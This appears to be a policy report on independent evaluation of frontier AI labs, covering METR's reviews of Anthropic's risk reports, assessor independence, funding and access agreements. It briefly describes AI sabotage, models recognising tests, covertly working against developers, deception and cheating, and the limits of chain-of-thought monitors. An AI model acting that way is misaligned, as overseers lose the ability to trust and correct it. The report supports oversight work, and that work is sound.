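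OpenAI has also asked for similar rules across the industry. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) describes a plan that would require developers to show that their safeguards were adequate each time their models reached an agreed threshold. The first check would cover how well people can monitor a model. The plan does not yet set the threshold or the standard for passing, the parts developers would find hardest to agree on.

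### Risk reports and outside review

A safety case is an argument that a system is safe enough. A risk report gives the developer's own estimate of a model's risks and the reasons for it. That estimate can rise, as it did in August 2026, when Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment risk from "very low" to "low".

A useful risk report names the models and dates it covers, divides the overall conclusion into smaller claims, and shows which evidence supports each one. Anthropic's February 2026 report also compares overall risks and benefits and reviews the company's progress on its plans. Anthropic removes passages from its public reports if they would directly help people misuse a model, or would reveal commercial secrets without enough public benefit.

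These reports go out of date quickly. The August report covered models as of 15 July, and Mowshowitz remarks in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the delay would have seemed fine a year earlier but now seemed long. When he wrote, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust had not used its power to request an outside review of the report.

METR developed its method for reviewing such reports in the 2025 pilot. It asked Anthropic to complete a checklist of assumptions that the company's argument depended on, interviewed key employees, and asked whether anyone had blown the whistle about the report. An early draft of the review listed 17 minor and six significant issues. After Anthropic revised its report, nine minor and three significant issues remained. METR has since used the method on single companies' reports, and its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed four developers together.

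### METR's review of the automated research argument

In March 2026 METR began to examine the section of Anthropic's February report on the danger that AI could cause a catastrophe by automating scientific research. Anthropic had concluded that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 and its less capable models was very low. It argued that Opus 4.6 could not easily do the job of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, and so was not close to automating AI research. It treated AI research as an early warning for other fields, such as biology. Because Opus 4.6 had reached the top of most of Anthropic's tests of independent work, the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

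METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* lists the confidential material METR received, including an internal review of the report, some results from Anthropic's monitoring for faster AI research, the survey questions, and details of how the company followed up with participants. METR could also draw on an earlier review, for which Anthropic had answered more than two dozen questions. Anthropic added an analysis of how its staff used the model and examples of the model's mistakes in correspondence with METR.

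METR judged each main claim by whether Anthropic had presented the evidence clearly and completely, whether the reasoning supported the claim, and whether METR agreed with it. It graded a problem as minor if it was very unlikely to change the conclusion, significant if it created real uncertainty without overturning the conclusion, and critical if it was likely to affect the conclusion itself.

The survey's most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software and tools around it. The lowest answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so all 16 employees could have put the chance at 49% and the result would still have been a unanimous "unlikely". METR called this a significant issue, because a company cannot show that a risk is very low with a question that doesn't distinguish 1% from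 49%.

At first, five of the 16 did not choose that answer. Three thought such a replacement was likely within three months, and two thought it was already possible. Anthropic contacted those five and reported that they had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic on reflection. Anthropic then stated in its report that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold, although one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR noted that following up only with people whose answers implied more risk could bias the results. The summaries METR received gave it no reason to think that Anthropic had applied strong pressure.

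The survey's wording may also have influenced the answers. Its introduction told employees that the survey was a main input for deciding whether the model had reached a higher risk level, and the key table asked about capabilities "that we don't expect to see". METR considered the wording and the small number of participants minor issues. It was more concerned about whether anyone could answer such a question accurately. Its experiments on software developers had made it sceptical that people judge AI's effect on their work well, especially when they have spent little time with a model.

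METR also found two significant gaps in the argument, which a perfect survey would not have filled:

- Anthropic gave no explicit argument that AI would automate AI research before it automated dangerous work in biology or cybersecurity. METR thought this was probably true, but wanted evidence, such as comparisons between models and human experts in each field.
- Anthropic ruled out only full automation. If AI wrote the code, ran the experiments and analysed the results while people chose the direction, research could still speed up enormously and bring the same dangers.

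METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on its own tests of the model and on Opus 4.6's months of public use without credible reports that it was automating a dangerous field of science. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had only had the evidence in the original report.

This was a serious criticism, even though METR and Anthropic reached the same conclusion. Months of uneventful public use can reassure a reviewer in April, but a company deciding whether to release a model does not have that record yet, so its own evidence has to be good enough.

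METR gave Anthropic a list of its disagreements on 25 March and a draft review on 14 April. Anthropic's only known response was two corrections that METR expected it to make. Anthropic would state that one employee had never directly answered the key question, and would add the word "modest" to its description of the improvements in that question. METR removed one significant and one minor issue from an updated version of its review. The corrections made the report's description of the survey more accurate, but they did not strengthen the survey as evidence or close either gap in the argument. For future surveys, METR recommended more participants, neutral wording and an option such as "<1% chance". It also suggested tracking earlier signs of acceleration, such as spending on AI research and improvements in algorithmic efficiency.

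### The contrast with the sabotage review

A few weeks earlier, METR had finished a more favourable review of Anthropic's separate report on sabotage by Opus 4.6, meaning the risk that the model's own actions could contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic shared a draft on 11 February that included the full text of the five passages it planned to redact. METR checked whether the redactions were justified and whether they hid anything that mattered to its disagreements, and found them broadly reasonable. METR sent its draft review on 25 February, and six days later Anthropic returned a revised report that resolved two significant and six minor issues.

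METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was "very low but not negligible". Its main objection was that Anthropic's tests of the model's behaviour might be unreliable if the model recognised them as tests. METR was more confident because the model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. It did not find the report's evidence inadequate overall, though it later reached that conclusion about the automated research section.

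The structure of the two arguments probably explains much of the difference. In the sabotage report, Anthropic argued that its training was unlikely to produce dangerous goals, that its tests had found none, that the model was unlikely to be able to hide them, and that the company's security and monitoring limited its ability to act on them. Anthropic cited the same survey of 16 employees as evidence of those limits, and METR criticised the survey there too, but most of the argument would hold even if the survey were weak. In the automated research section, the survey was the main evidence, so METR needed other reasons to accept the conclusion.

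## Choosing assessors and protecting their independence

METR takes no money from AI companies, so it could publish its view that Anthropic's evidence on automated research was inadequate without risking income. An assessor that depended on Anthropic's fees might have reached the same view but worded it more gently, and readers could not have known that it had softened its wording. Whoever chooses an assessor therefore has to consider whether reporting a serious fault would threaten its income, as well as whether it is able to find one.

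Currently, developers usually choose their own assessors. Experts told Reuters that this practice is a concern at both Anthropic and OpenAI, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*.

### What to test in a candidate

An assessor who is competent to judge one risk may not be competent to judge another. Vals AI, a commercial evaluator, builds tests of how well models do industry-specific tasks. That work may help a bank choose a model, but it doesn't qualify anyone to judge whether a model's advice on growing a virus would work. A candidate should show that the people who would do the assessment have worked on the same risk before, and that their method suits AI. Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* points out that a model can give different answers to the same input, so running a test once isn't enough to verify its behavior.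 A developer or regulator could also give the candidate a model with several faults it already knows about and count how many the candidate finds.

A company's reason for hiring an assessor affects which one it chooses. The Frontier Model Forum lists three reasons: to confirm a company's claim, to add an independent method, and to supply missing expertise. A company that lacks biologists might accept a specialist who has some commercial ties to it. Those ties matter much more if the company wants outsiders to believe its claim about biological risk.

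Clients should also check an assessor's security, since the assessor may hold unreleased models, dangerous test questions and details of safeguards. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in March 2026 and that attackers later probed its public-facing systems. METR and its security consultants believe that nobody reached sensitive information in either incident. Any well-known assessor will attract attackers, and one that describes its incidents gives clients more evidence to judge it by than one that claims to have had none. Clients should still ask for the results of a recent outside penetration test before sending anything confidential.

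Even the best-known organisations have limited capacity. CNBC (2026) put METR's full-time staff at fewer than 50, and six METR employees now work inside Anthropic. If all six companies that signed the White House Accord each wanted six people, METR would need 36, more than 70% of its staff. A client should therefore ask who will do the work and what other work they have committed to that month.

The client needs to know what share of the assessor's income comes from the developer, including payment in kind. METR says it uses "significant free tokens", which means free use of companies' models. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that AVERI, the audit institute Brundage founded, refuses cash from frontier developers and their executives but accepts credits for using models from six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Free use is easier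 to defend than cash, because an assessor has to run the models anyway and can't pay salaries with credits. But a developer can withdraw it, and large tests may then become too expensive.

Individual staff can have conflicts too. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) warns that assessors recruit from AI companies, whose former employees usually have to wait before they can sell their shares. Someone who left OpenAI last year could gain or lose a lot of money from a report on OpenAI. The assessor can keep that person off the OpenAI team, but the team then loses the employee who knows the company's systems best. The paper also warns about staff who later take jobs at companies they have assessed. Requiring them to wait, perhaps for a year, would reduce the temptation to please a future employer.

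A whole organisation can face the same temptation. Mowshowitz relays a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire, one of its four assessors, for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire turned it down. Goodfire deserves credit for refusing, but a firm that OpenAI might one day buy still has a reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI. OpenAI's researchers are the main audience for Goodfire's findings, and Mowshowitz thought the arrangement looked much like contract work.

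Assessors can have ties to a developer that involve no money. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, has questioned METR's independence because of its links to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR replies that it takes no funding from AI companies or their executives, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. That doesn't address friendships or shared opinions, which are hard to avoid in a field this small. METR has criticized Anthropic's risk report, which is some evidence that these links haven't made it timid. An assessor with such ties can list them in each report and invite a reviewer who doesn't share them.

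### Nonprofits, firms and government institutes

| Kind of assessor | Main advantage | Main weakness | What to ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofits, such as METR and SecureBio | Deep knowledge of particular risks; some refuse developers' money | Small staffs; reliance on donors and free use of models | Who are the largest donors, and when does their money run out? |
| Commercial evaluators, such as Vals AI | Can raise money and hire quickly | Need repeat customers and growth | What share of revenue comes from the largest customer? |
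| Consultancies, such as Accenture | Many staff; can survive the loss of any one client | Often sell other services to developers, or with them | What is all the other business worth? |
| Government institutes, such as the UK's AI Security Institute | No need for fees from developers | Access mostly by agreement; budgets and priorities can change with a government | Can the institute publish a finding that embarrasses its own government? |

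Donors and investors have recently put much more money into the field. METR says it raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. It received $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024. CNBC reports that Vals AI grew from eight employees to about 30 during 2026 and announced a $40 million funding round in August. Even so, Kevin Werbach, who directs an AI accountability laboratory at the Wharton business school, told CNBC that the system of evaluators was "not robust enough right now".

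Government institutes have ties to the private assessors. The AI Security Institute is among METR's funders, and the European AI Office pays METR for technical help with assessing loss of control. In July 2026, nine countries and the EU issued a guide to good practice for outside evaluators, the *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), through their institutes' International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

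A developer assessing a serious biological risk would do best to use two assessors with different weaknesses. For example, a nonprofit could test the model, and a government institute could repeat the most important tests. The second opinion would add much less if both assessors relied on the same donors or the same client.

### Who pays

Suppose an evaluator costs $500,000 a month to run, earns the same amount, and has $1 million in the bank. If one developer provides 75% of its income and leaves after a harsh report, the evaluator loses $375,000 a month and runs out of money in less than three months. If that developer had provided only 10% of its income, the evaluator would lose $50,000 a month and its savings would last 20 months, which is probably long enough to find another client.

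The evaluator's director knows these figures before anyone writes the report, so the developer doesn't need to threaten anything. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, described the assessor's worry to CNBC: "Is my business going to dry up?" The dependent evaluator would need $4.5 million in savings to survive for a year without laying anyone off.

Having the developer pay the assessor is the quickest arrangement to set up, and it puts the cost on the company that creates the risk. Its weakness is that an assessor who wants to be hired again has a reason to soften its findings. A contract can reduce this pressure if it lasts several years, sets the fee in advance and prevents the developer from ending it because of a finding. But the assessor will still be thinking about renewal in the last year.

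A nonprofit funded by donors can report what it likes about a developer, as METR has done. But Koivula and Tlaie wrote in 2025 that philanthropic money was unpredictable and too scarce to support the whole field. METR, a respected organisation, has recently raised a lot, but less famous assessors and routine annual checks may not attract the same support. Donors may also hold strong opinions about AI, so an assessor should name its large donors.

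Koivula and Tlaie propose that each leading company pay 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI into a common fund. At the spending levels they used, $19 billion to $100 billion, each company would contribute roughly $10 million to $50 million, which they compare with the audit fees of large listed companies. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, which would both choose and pay the assessors. Having the fund choose them is the most valuable part of the plan, because a developer that selects its own assessor can favour a lenient one even if someone else pays. The plan's weakness is that contributions would be voluntary, so companies could stop paying after a bad report. A compulsory levy would prevent that but would need a law.

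When the state pays for assessments, the assessor does not depend on the developer for money. It depends instead on politicians, who may want a national AI company to succeed or may cut the budget after an election. State funding is probably most useful for risks that can't be assessed without classified information, and as a second source of income for nonprofit assessors.

### Anthropic's choice of Accenture

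On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei proposed embedding outside evaluators, Anthropic named the consultancy Accenture as its first. Faculty, an AI company Accenture had acquired, leads the work, which includes attacking models to find weaknesses, testing safeguards and assessing whether models behave as intended. Accenture cites Faculty's experience testing models for leading AI laboratories and working for governments.

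*Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (Anthropic, 2026) says that Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such work. It doesn't follow from this figure how much Anthropic will pay Accenture. Even if Anthropic paid Accenture $1 billion over the five years, that would be $200 million a year, or about 0.3% of Accenture's annual revenue of roughly $70 billion. Unlike the hypothetical evaluator, Accenture would easily survive losing the contract, though the Faculty team that does the work might not.

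The larger conflict comes from Accenture's other business with Anthropic. In December 2025 the two companies formed a joint business group to sell services built on Claude. Anthropic said then that about 30,000 Accenture staff would be trained to use Claude, and that tens of thousands of Accenture developers would get its coding tool in what would be its largest deployment. The companies have also launched a joint security product, Cyber.AI, which Accenture promotes to its customers. If Faculty found that Claude tended to break into systems during security work, the finding could damage a product that Faculty's parent company sells.

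In an open letter published on the same day as Anthropic's announcement, the AI Evaluator Forum asked that embedded evaluators have no "other significant commercial business" with frontier developers. The letter also covers ownership and pay. No frontier developer owns Accenture, and nothing public suggests that its pay depends on its findings, but its joint business with Anthropic clearly breaks the condition on commercial business. Tom's Guide also contrasted the letter with the joint business group in *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

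Anthropic acknowledges part of the problem, saying that no settled system exists for funding independent evaluation and that money should eventually come from pooled or government sources. It decided to pay Accenture directly because the work was urgent. It also argues that Accenture knows how businesses use AI in practice, and that evaluators do not reduce Anthropic's own responsibility for safety. The agreement is not exclusive on either side, according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*. Anthropic planned to bring in further evaluators, and it has since given METR, which uses its own funds, wider access and freedom to publish.

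Stanciuc (2026) points out in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic is paying for the work and that the first firm it chose, Accenture, also sells Claude. The lack of a pooled fund explains the payment but not the choice of firm. Accenture would face the same difficulty if it worked for OpenAI instead, because it announced a similar commercial partnership with OpenAI a few days before the one with Anthropic (Constellation Research, *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale*, 2025).

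Anthropic's policy proposals from June 2026 could allow this arrangement. Under them, an evaluator should have no financial interest in the developer, and individual reviewers should have no major conflicts of interest. A Faculty team that never works on Claude sales might meet the second condition, even though its parent company depends on those sales. Under the Illinois law, a court might have to decide whether a joint business group counts as a financial interest.

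Accenture could reduce the conflict by not tying the evaluators' pay to Claude sales, giving managers of the joint business group no say in the evaluators' reports or careers, and publishing how much it earns in total through Anthropic. The team could then be very useful for finding faults that Anthropic's staff have missed. A favourable report from it would still be weak evidence for the public unless METR or another assessor without commercial ties had reached the same conclusion.

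### When the EU Code requires outside evaluators

The EU's Code of Practice requires signatories to have independent outside evaluators test models that pose systemic risk, in addition to doing their own testing. These evaluators must have expertise in the risk, experience testing models, and adequate information security, and must have agreed to protect confidential information.

The Code allows two exceptions. The first applies when the provider can show that, for the risk in question, the model is at least as safe as a comparable one that has already passed a full assessment. This avoids repeating expensive tests for a small update. The second applies when the provider searches early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and still cannot appoint a qualified evaluator. The provider must then account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

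The second exception is reasonable in a field where one leading assessor has fewer than 50 staff, but it could also reward a half-hearted search. A company might offer too little time or insist on a veto over publication, then truthfully report that nobody suitable had accepted. The AI Office can check by asking to see the call for assessors, the terms offered and the replies.

### How states qualify assessors

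California is trying to make qualified assessors easier to identify through two laws that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors, with standards for their independence, transparency and integrity, according to CIO Dive. SB 813 provides for a smaller group of independent verification organisations, which the state designates as expert in assessing the risks of AI. Customers could use the registry to find auditors and the designation to see which organisations' expertise the state has checked.

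*Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, describes SB 813 as a voluntary framework. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the state's Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to carry out its duties to choose and regulate IVOs. The agency must also hold working groups on standards and report their findings to the legislature. Each IVO must report every year, starting no earlier than 12 months after its designation. If the agency designates the first IVO at the end of 2027, that IVO's first report will not arrive before the end of 2028.

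CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) preserves earlier versions of the bill, one of which would have protected developers whose models a designated body had certified. If someone sued over injury or damage caused by a certified model, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the plaintiff proved otherwise. Lawmakers left this presumption out of the final law, which gives developers less reason to look for a lenient assessor, but also less reason to hire an IVO at all.

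California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) analysed a later draft in July. Under that draft, the state could suspend an auditor from the registry for breaking the relevant standards, misrepresenting facts in a report, having conflicts of interest that harm independence, keeping poor records, or acting in a way that casts doubt on the auditor's integrity or competence. These grounds are a good model for the agency, because an assessor can pass every test at the start and take on a conflicting contract a year later.

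Connecticut and Virginia have also taken steps towards IVOs. Virginia's is a study of the idea. Fathom, the nonprofit that sponsored SB 813, helped draft the FRONTIER Act, which would bring IVOs into federal law.

### Should assessors compete for developers' business?

Fathom published its plan for a market of independent verification organisations (IVOs) in June 2025. The government would set safety standards in terms of results, such as an acceptable level of harm, and license private bodies to check whether companies met them. Developers could choose whether to join. Those that did would pick a licensed body and gain some protection from lawsuits if they passed. An IVO that failed to uphold the standards would lose its licence. Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Jack Clark of Anthropic had described a similar market in 2023, in which the private bodies could also impose meaningful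 penalties on the developers they supervised.

Supporters expect competition to produce better tests faster than a government agency could. Officials would decide how much danger is acceptable, which is a political question, and specialists would assess how much there is. Fathom's chief executive, Andrew Freedman, also thinks licensing would make assessors more honest. He told CNBC that without government oversight, assessors could come to depend on the large laboratories' money and "start rubber-stamping stuff".

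In *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, Scholl argues that licensed assessors would also be lenient to keep clients. His main example is the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 crash, which had government approval. Banks bundled loans into packages and paid an agency to rate how safe each package was. If an analyst refused to give the highest rating, the bank could go to a competitor. A strict agency would have lost business at once, whereas lax agencies faced penalties only years later, and those penalties never threatened their survival.

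Scholl expects an IVO to do the minimum the government demands and to compete on speed and price. He also doubts that customers would correct this. Building buyers want strict fire rules because they could be harmed in a fire, but some AI buyers might prefer a lightly checked model with more features, since much of the harm from a serious failure would fall on others.

The comparison is strong where a developer chooses and pays its assessor, and where a bad assessment may do no visible harm for years. It may understate the problem, because an AI assessor has only a handful of frontier developers as possible clients. It applies much less to an assessor like METR, which loses no fee when a developer is unhappy. Scholl's argument is therefore mainly against letting the developer choose its assessor, and the proposed remedies differ in how far they prevent that.

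Fathom would rely on the threat of losing a licence, which works only if the government notices poor assessments before a disaster and is willing to act. Scholl points out that governments have avoided destroying large accounting firms because so few remain, and that the accountants of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed, faced a fine of just $745,000. There are also few competent AI assessors, so officials would probably hesitate to revoke their licences.

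The penalties Hadfield and Clark propose would let a strict assessor punish a developer without giving up its own fees, but the developer could still move to a more lenient assessor the following year.

Pooled funding protects assessors' independence only if the fund also chooses the assessor. Koivula and Tlaie propose that the fund do so, and they would replace an assessor that has worked with the same company for a set period. Rotation keeps the two sides from growing too close, but each new assessor needs time to learn the company's systems.

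Random assignment is the most direct way to stop developers from shopping for a lenient assessor. Suppose a state has licensed three assessors, and one of them passes everything. A developer that can choose will hire that one every year. If the state instead draws a name at random each year, the developer has a one in three chance of getting the lax assessor in any given year, and about a 4% chance of getting it three years in a row. Scholl objects that random assignment would also destroy the competition meant to improve the tests, since good assessors would win no more work than bad ones.

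That drawback seems acceptable, and the state could recover some of the benefit by giving more assignments to assessors whose findings held up when others repeated the work. The shortage of specialists is a harder problem. If only one licensed body understands biological weapons, selecting at random makes no difference, so random assignment has to wait until there are several competent assessors for each risk.

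## Agreeing what assessors may see and publish

Random assignment would stop a developer from picking a lenient assessor, but even a strict assessor can judge only what the developer shows it. An assessor who can only chat with the finished model cannot find out how the company trained it or whether it misbehaved while employees were using it. The two sides therefore sign an access agreement, which states what the assessor may examine, under what conditions, and what it may publish afterwards.

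### The terms to settle

| Term | What the agreement should state | What remains unknown without it |
|---|---|---|
| Models and checkpoints | Which models, including unreleased ones, and which checkpoints (copies saved during training) | What the newest models can do, and when in training a bad behaviour appeared |
| Training and monitoring records | Which training runs and dates, and who picks the samples | Whether the company rewarded the behaviour, and how often it happened in real work |
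| Staff | Whom the assessor may interview, and whether a manager may attend | Whether people follow the written procedure |
| Internal messages | Which channels and dates the assessor may search | Who knew about a problem, and when |
| Computing power | How much, and who pays for it | Whether a model lacked an ability or the assessor ran out of attempts |
| Time | How many working days, and how long before a launch | Whether the records nobody had time to read contain faults |
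| Security | Where the work happens, on whose devices, and who can read the notes | Anything that depends on evidence too sensitive to leave the building |
| Redaction | What the developer may remove, and who decides in doubtful cases | Whether the evidence supports the published conclusion |
| Publication | Whether the developer must approve the report, and the latest release date | Whether silence means a good result or a blocked report |
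| Disputes | Who settles a disagreement, and how quickly | Whether the developer had a good reason to refuse a request |

An assessor can have excellent access to a model and still know little about the company that developed it. In June 2026 OpenAI gave METR the finished version of its GPT-5.6 Sol model, a "railfree" version, the model's raw chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before answering) and some written answers about the company's main safety claims. METR could test the model's abilities directly, but had only OpenAI's answers for anything it could not test. METR (2026) disclosed at the top of its post about the results that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the post. Readers therefore knew that OpenAI could have blocked unwelcome statements, but not whether it had done so.

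Even when a company opens all its records, assessors may not have time to read them. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research spent two days at OpenAI's offices after the Hugging Face break-in, then returned twice, for six days in all. If three people each read a new transcript every ten minutes for eight hours a day, they would finish 864 in six days. The researchers had far more material than they could read, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three, wrote afterwards that the agents' work was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

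Developers seem least willing to share internal messages, but assessors can learn things from them that they can't learn from any test of a model. The two OpenAI employees who warned about poor monitoring before the break-in did so by email, so an assessor with access to those emails could have found the warning.

### Four levels of assurance

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues set out what each of their four AI Assurance Levels requires. At higher levels, auditors must see more, spend longer on the audit and rely less on what the company tells them.

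- Level 1 is an audit of particular systems over a limited period. The auditor sees little confidential material and has to accept much of what the company states. This is close to the best outside testing that developers already allowed, and the paper recommends it as a baseline for every frontier developer.
- Level 2 requires much more confidential information and covers the way the company manages risk as well as its models. The paper recommends it as the near-term goal for the most advanced developers.
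- Levels 3 and 4 aim for confidence that would survive an attempt to deceive the auditor. At Level 4 the checking is continuous. Kahn describes this level as "treaty grade", meaning that countries could rely on it in an international agreement. Auditors would still have to develop many of the methods.

Without the levels, "independently audited" could describe either a week of testing through a public interface or a year inside the company. A bank choosing a customer-service model may need only Level 1. A government deciding whether to believe a rival country's promise to pause training would need Level 4, because the rival might have strong reasons to cheat.

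### Why developers set limits

Developers give three main reasons for withholding information, the most serious of which is security. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some of the information behind its safety work would be useful to malicious actors. Giving more people access to an unreleased model also creates more passwords that a thief might steal.

Trade secrets are another reason. Assessors often work for several developers, so one who learns Anthropic's training methods in March might be working for OpenAI in June. Even an honest assessor may find it hard to forget a good idea. But a person familiar with past dealings with the companies told Reuters that information the companies regard as crucial intellectual property can also be relevant to a model's risks, and that this leads to disputes and redactions.

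The third reason is customers' privacy. People who typed medical or business details into a chatbot did not agree to let an outside researcher read what they wrote. This is a good reason to remove names and personal details from records of how customers use a model, but a weaker reason to withhold all the records, since some misuse appears only there.

A developer can respond to these concerns by limiting what assessors see or what they publish. Limits on publication are usually easier to defend. If Anthropic shows METR a training method and then redacts it from the published report, readers lose the details but still get a conclusion that takes them into account. If Anthropic never shows METR the method, readers lose the details and METR's conclusion is also weaker.

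### Anthropic's agreement with METR

Anthropic announced on 15 October 2026 that it had begun giving METR employee-like access. Six METR staff have desks at the company, use Anthropic hardware, and have about the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* adds that Anthropic encourages employees to share information with the METR staff as they would with a colleague working on alignment risks.

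The team cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture (their internal design). Anthropic withholds the architecture because evaluators may also work for other companies, but says it generally tries to share it, after internal approval, when the stakes justify this. METR would need to know, for example, if a new design let a model do more of its reasoning without writing it down, because monitors that read the written reasoning would catch less. To limit leaks, the six team members work separately from the rest of METR. Even METR researchers who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects cannot see the team's work.

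Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about risks, incidents or the company's practices. It can require redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance, and METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing the redacted material. Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking significant control over what outside reviewers published. A person familiar with the talks said that Anthropic had since become more open.

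METR's terms are the most generous of three tiers that Anthropic is developing:

- Evaluators with the least access investigate a narrow question and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio has these terms for its review of the chemical and biological weapons chapter in Anthropic's August risk report.
- Evaluators in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can dispute in public.
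- METR has similar publication rights, together with employee-like access.

Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom after the review. Until then, if SecureBio publishes nothing, outsiders will not know whether it is still working or has failed to get permission to publish. Accenture's work is also at an early stage, and Accenture has narrower rights than METR.

Critics doubt that six visitors can supervise a company of Anthropic's size. Jacob Krell, of the security firm Suzu Labs, argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that employee-level access will bring the team as many documents as employees handle, and that keeping up with them will take most of its capacity. Anthropic compares the arrangement to the government examiners who work inside large banks, but admits the comparison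 is imperfect. Krell replies that banks get whole teams of examiners, rotating staff and decades of established procedure. He still prefers the arrangement to nothing, and John Strand of Black Hills Information Security called it the best news he had seen all week.

Bank examiners also have legal authority. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, written after Amodei's pledge but before the terms were public, objects that METR has no authority that Anthropic cannot take away. The October terms do not change that, but they do make it harder for Anthropic to withdraw METR's access, because METR could tell the public, and a company that had just praised independent evaluation would have to explain why.

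### OpenAI's four pilots

OpenAI announced its programme a month later, on 16 November. Each of the four assessors has its own task and its own terms:

- Apollo Research has a team of six at OpenAI for four months to look for signs that models covertly work against the company. According to Mother Jones, OpenAI can withhold information on grounds of "technical infeasibility, security risks, or IP protection".
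- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that the company's own tests and monitors may have missed. Within that run METR sets its own priorities and can sample checkpoints, records of the model's attempts at tasks, and alerts from monitoring. The two sides have also agreed in outline on a separate test of OpenAI's monitors.
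- Transluce will spend six weeks from early December reviewing the tests that OpenAI uses to detect deception, manipulation and cheating.
- Goodfire will examine the internal workings of models during training and publish some of what it learns.

OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that METR's work will be "less expansive" than the assessment METR proposed in October. Ideally, METR had wanted outside researchers to have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying the same question. Because METR will examine only the largest run, finding no serious misbehaviour there would not rule it out in a smaller run with weaker monitoring.

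The most detailed public account of the terms comes from Transluce, one of the assessors. Its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes access to a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, along with selected tests, a large number of transcripts and safety case documents. Transluce can ask for more, and OpenAI decides whether to provide it. OpenAI also approves each Transluce staff member and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce accepts no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs and supplies devices and a workspace.

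| | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and its assessors |
|---|---|---|
| People and time | Six METR staff; Amodei pledged "ongoing" access | Six Apollo staff for four months; Transluce for six weeks |
| What they can see | Roughly what Anthropic's risk assessment teams see | Selected models, tests, training data and records, depending on the task |
| What they can't see | Customer data, legally privileged material and, usually, model architecture | Internal Slack messages, and anything OpenAI declines to add |
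| Staff | Anthropic encourages employees to share information | Apollo and Transluce deal with staff OpenAI has approved; assessors can ask for others |
| Publication | No veto | Transluce can't publish results on internal-only models; Apollo needs confirmation of what staff tell it |
| Redaction | Narrow categories fixed in advance | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Disputes | METR can object in public | Transluce can go to executives and a board committee, and can report refusals |

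Transluce's pilot looks like Level 1 on the scale that Brundage and colleagues propose, and METR's arrangement at Anthropic is nearer to Level 2. Neither would reliably catch a company that deliberately hid something, because the company controls the systems the assessors use for their searches.

### Altman's pledge and OpenAI's reply

Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to the employee-like access that Altman promised in September. This is stronger evidence than a critic's statement, because Transluce negotiated the terms and has no obvious reason to make them sound worse than they are.

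Mowshowitz welcomes the programme, which he considers valuable work by credible assessors, but concludes that it does not meet Altman's commitment. He also points out that OpenAI connected the programme with the White House Accord and did not mention the pledge. The accord asks only for an outside auditor or evaluator, so OpenAI may well have met it while falling short of what Altman said. Mother Jones objects that OpenAI has the final say on much of what the assessors investigate and gives each of them different terms. (Its parent organisation is suing OpenAI.)

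The rules on speaking to staff have drawn some of the sharpest criticism. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantial. According to NPR, Sydney Von Arx of Nightingale said that employees help assessors find their blind spots. An employee with something to report about a manager is probably the person an assessor most needs to hear from, but is the least likely to speak once the company has joined the conversation.

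OpenAI says the access is deep where it matters. Lama Ahmad, who leads its assurance work, said assessors would get some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use, chosen because they matter most for checking key safety claims. The company adds that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. Access may also widen, since Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027, though they have not yet settled the details.

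A short pilot is a sensible way to find out whether outsiders can work with unreleased models without leaks. OpenAI's other explanation, that no standards exist yet for embedded assessments, is less convincing because Anthropic had no such standards either when it agreed to wider terms with METR a month earlier.

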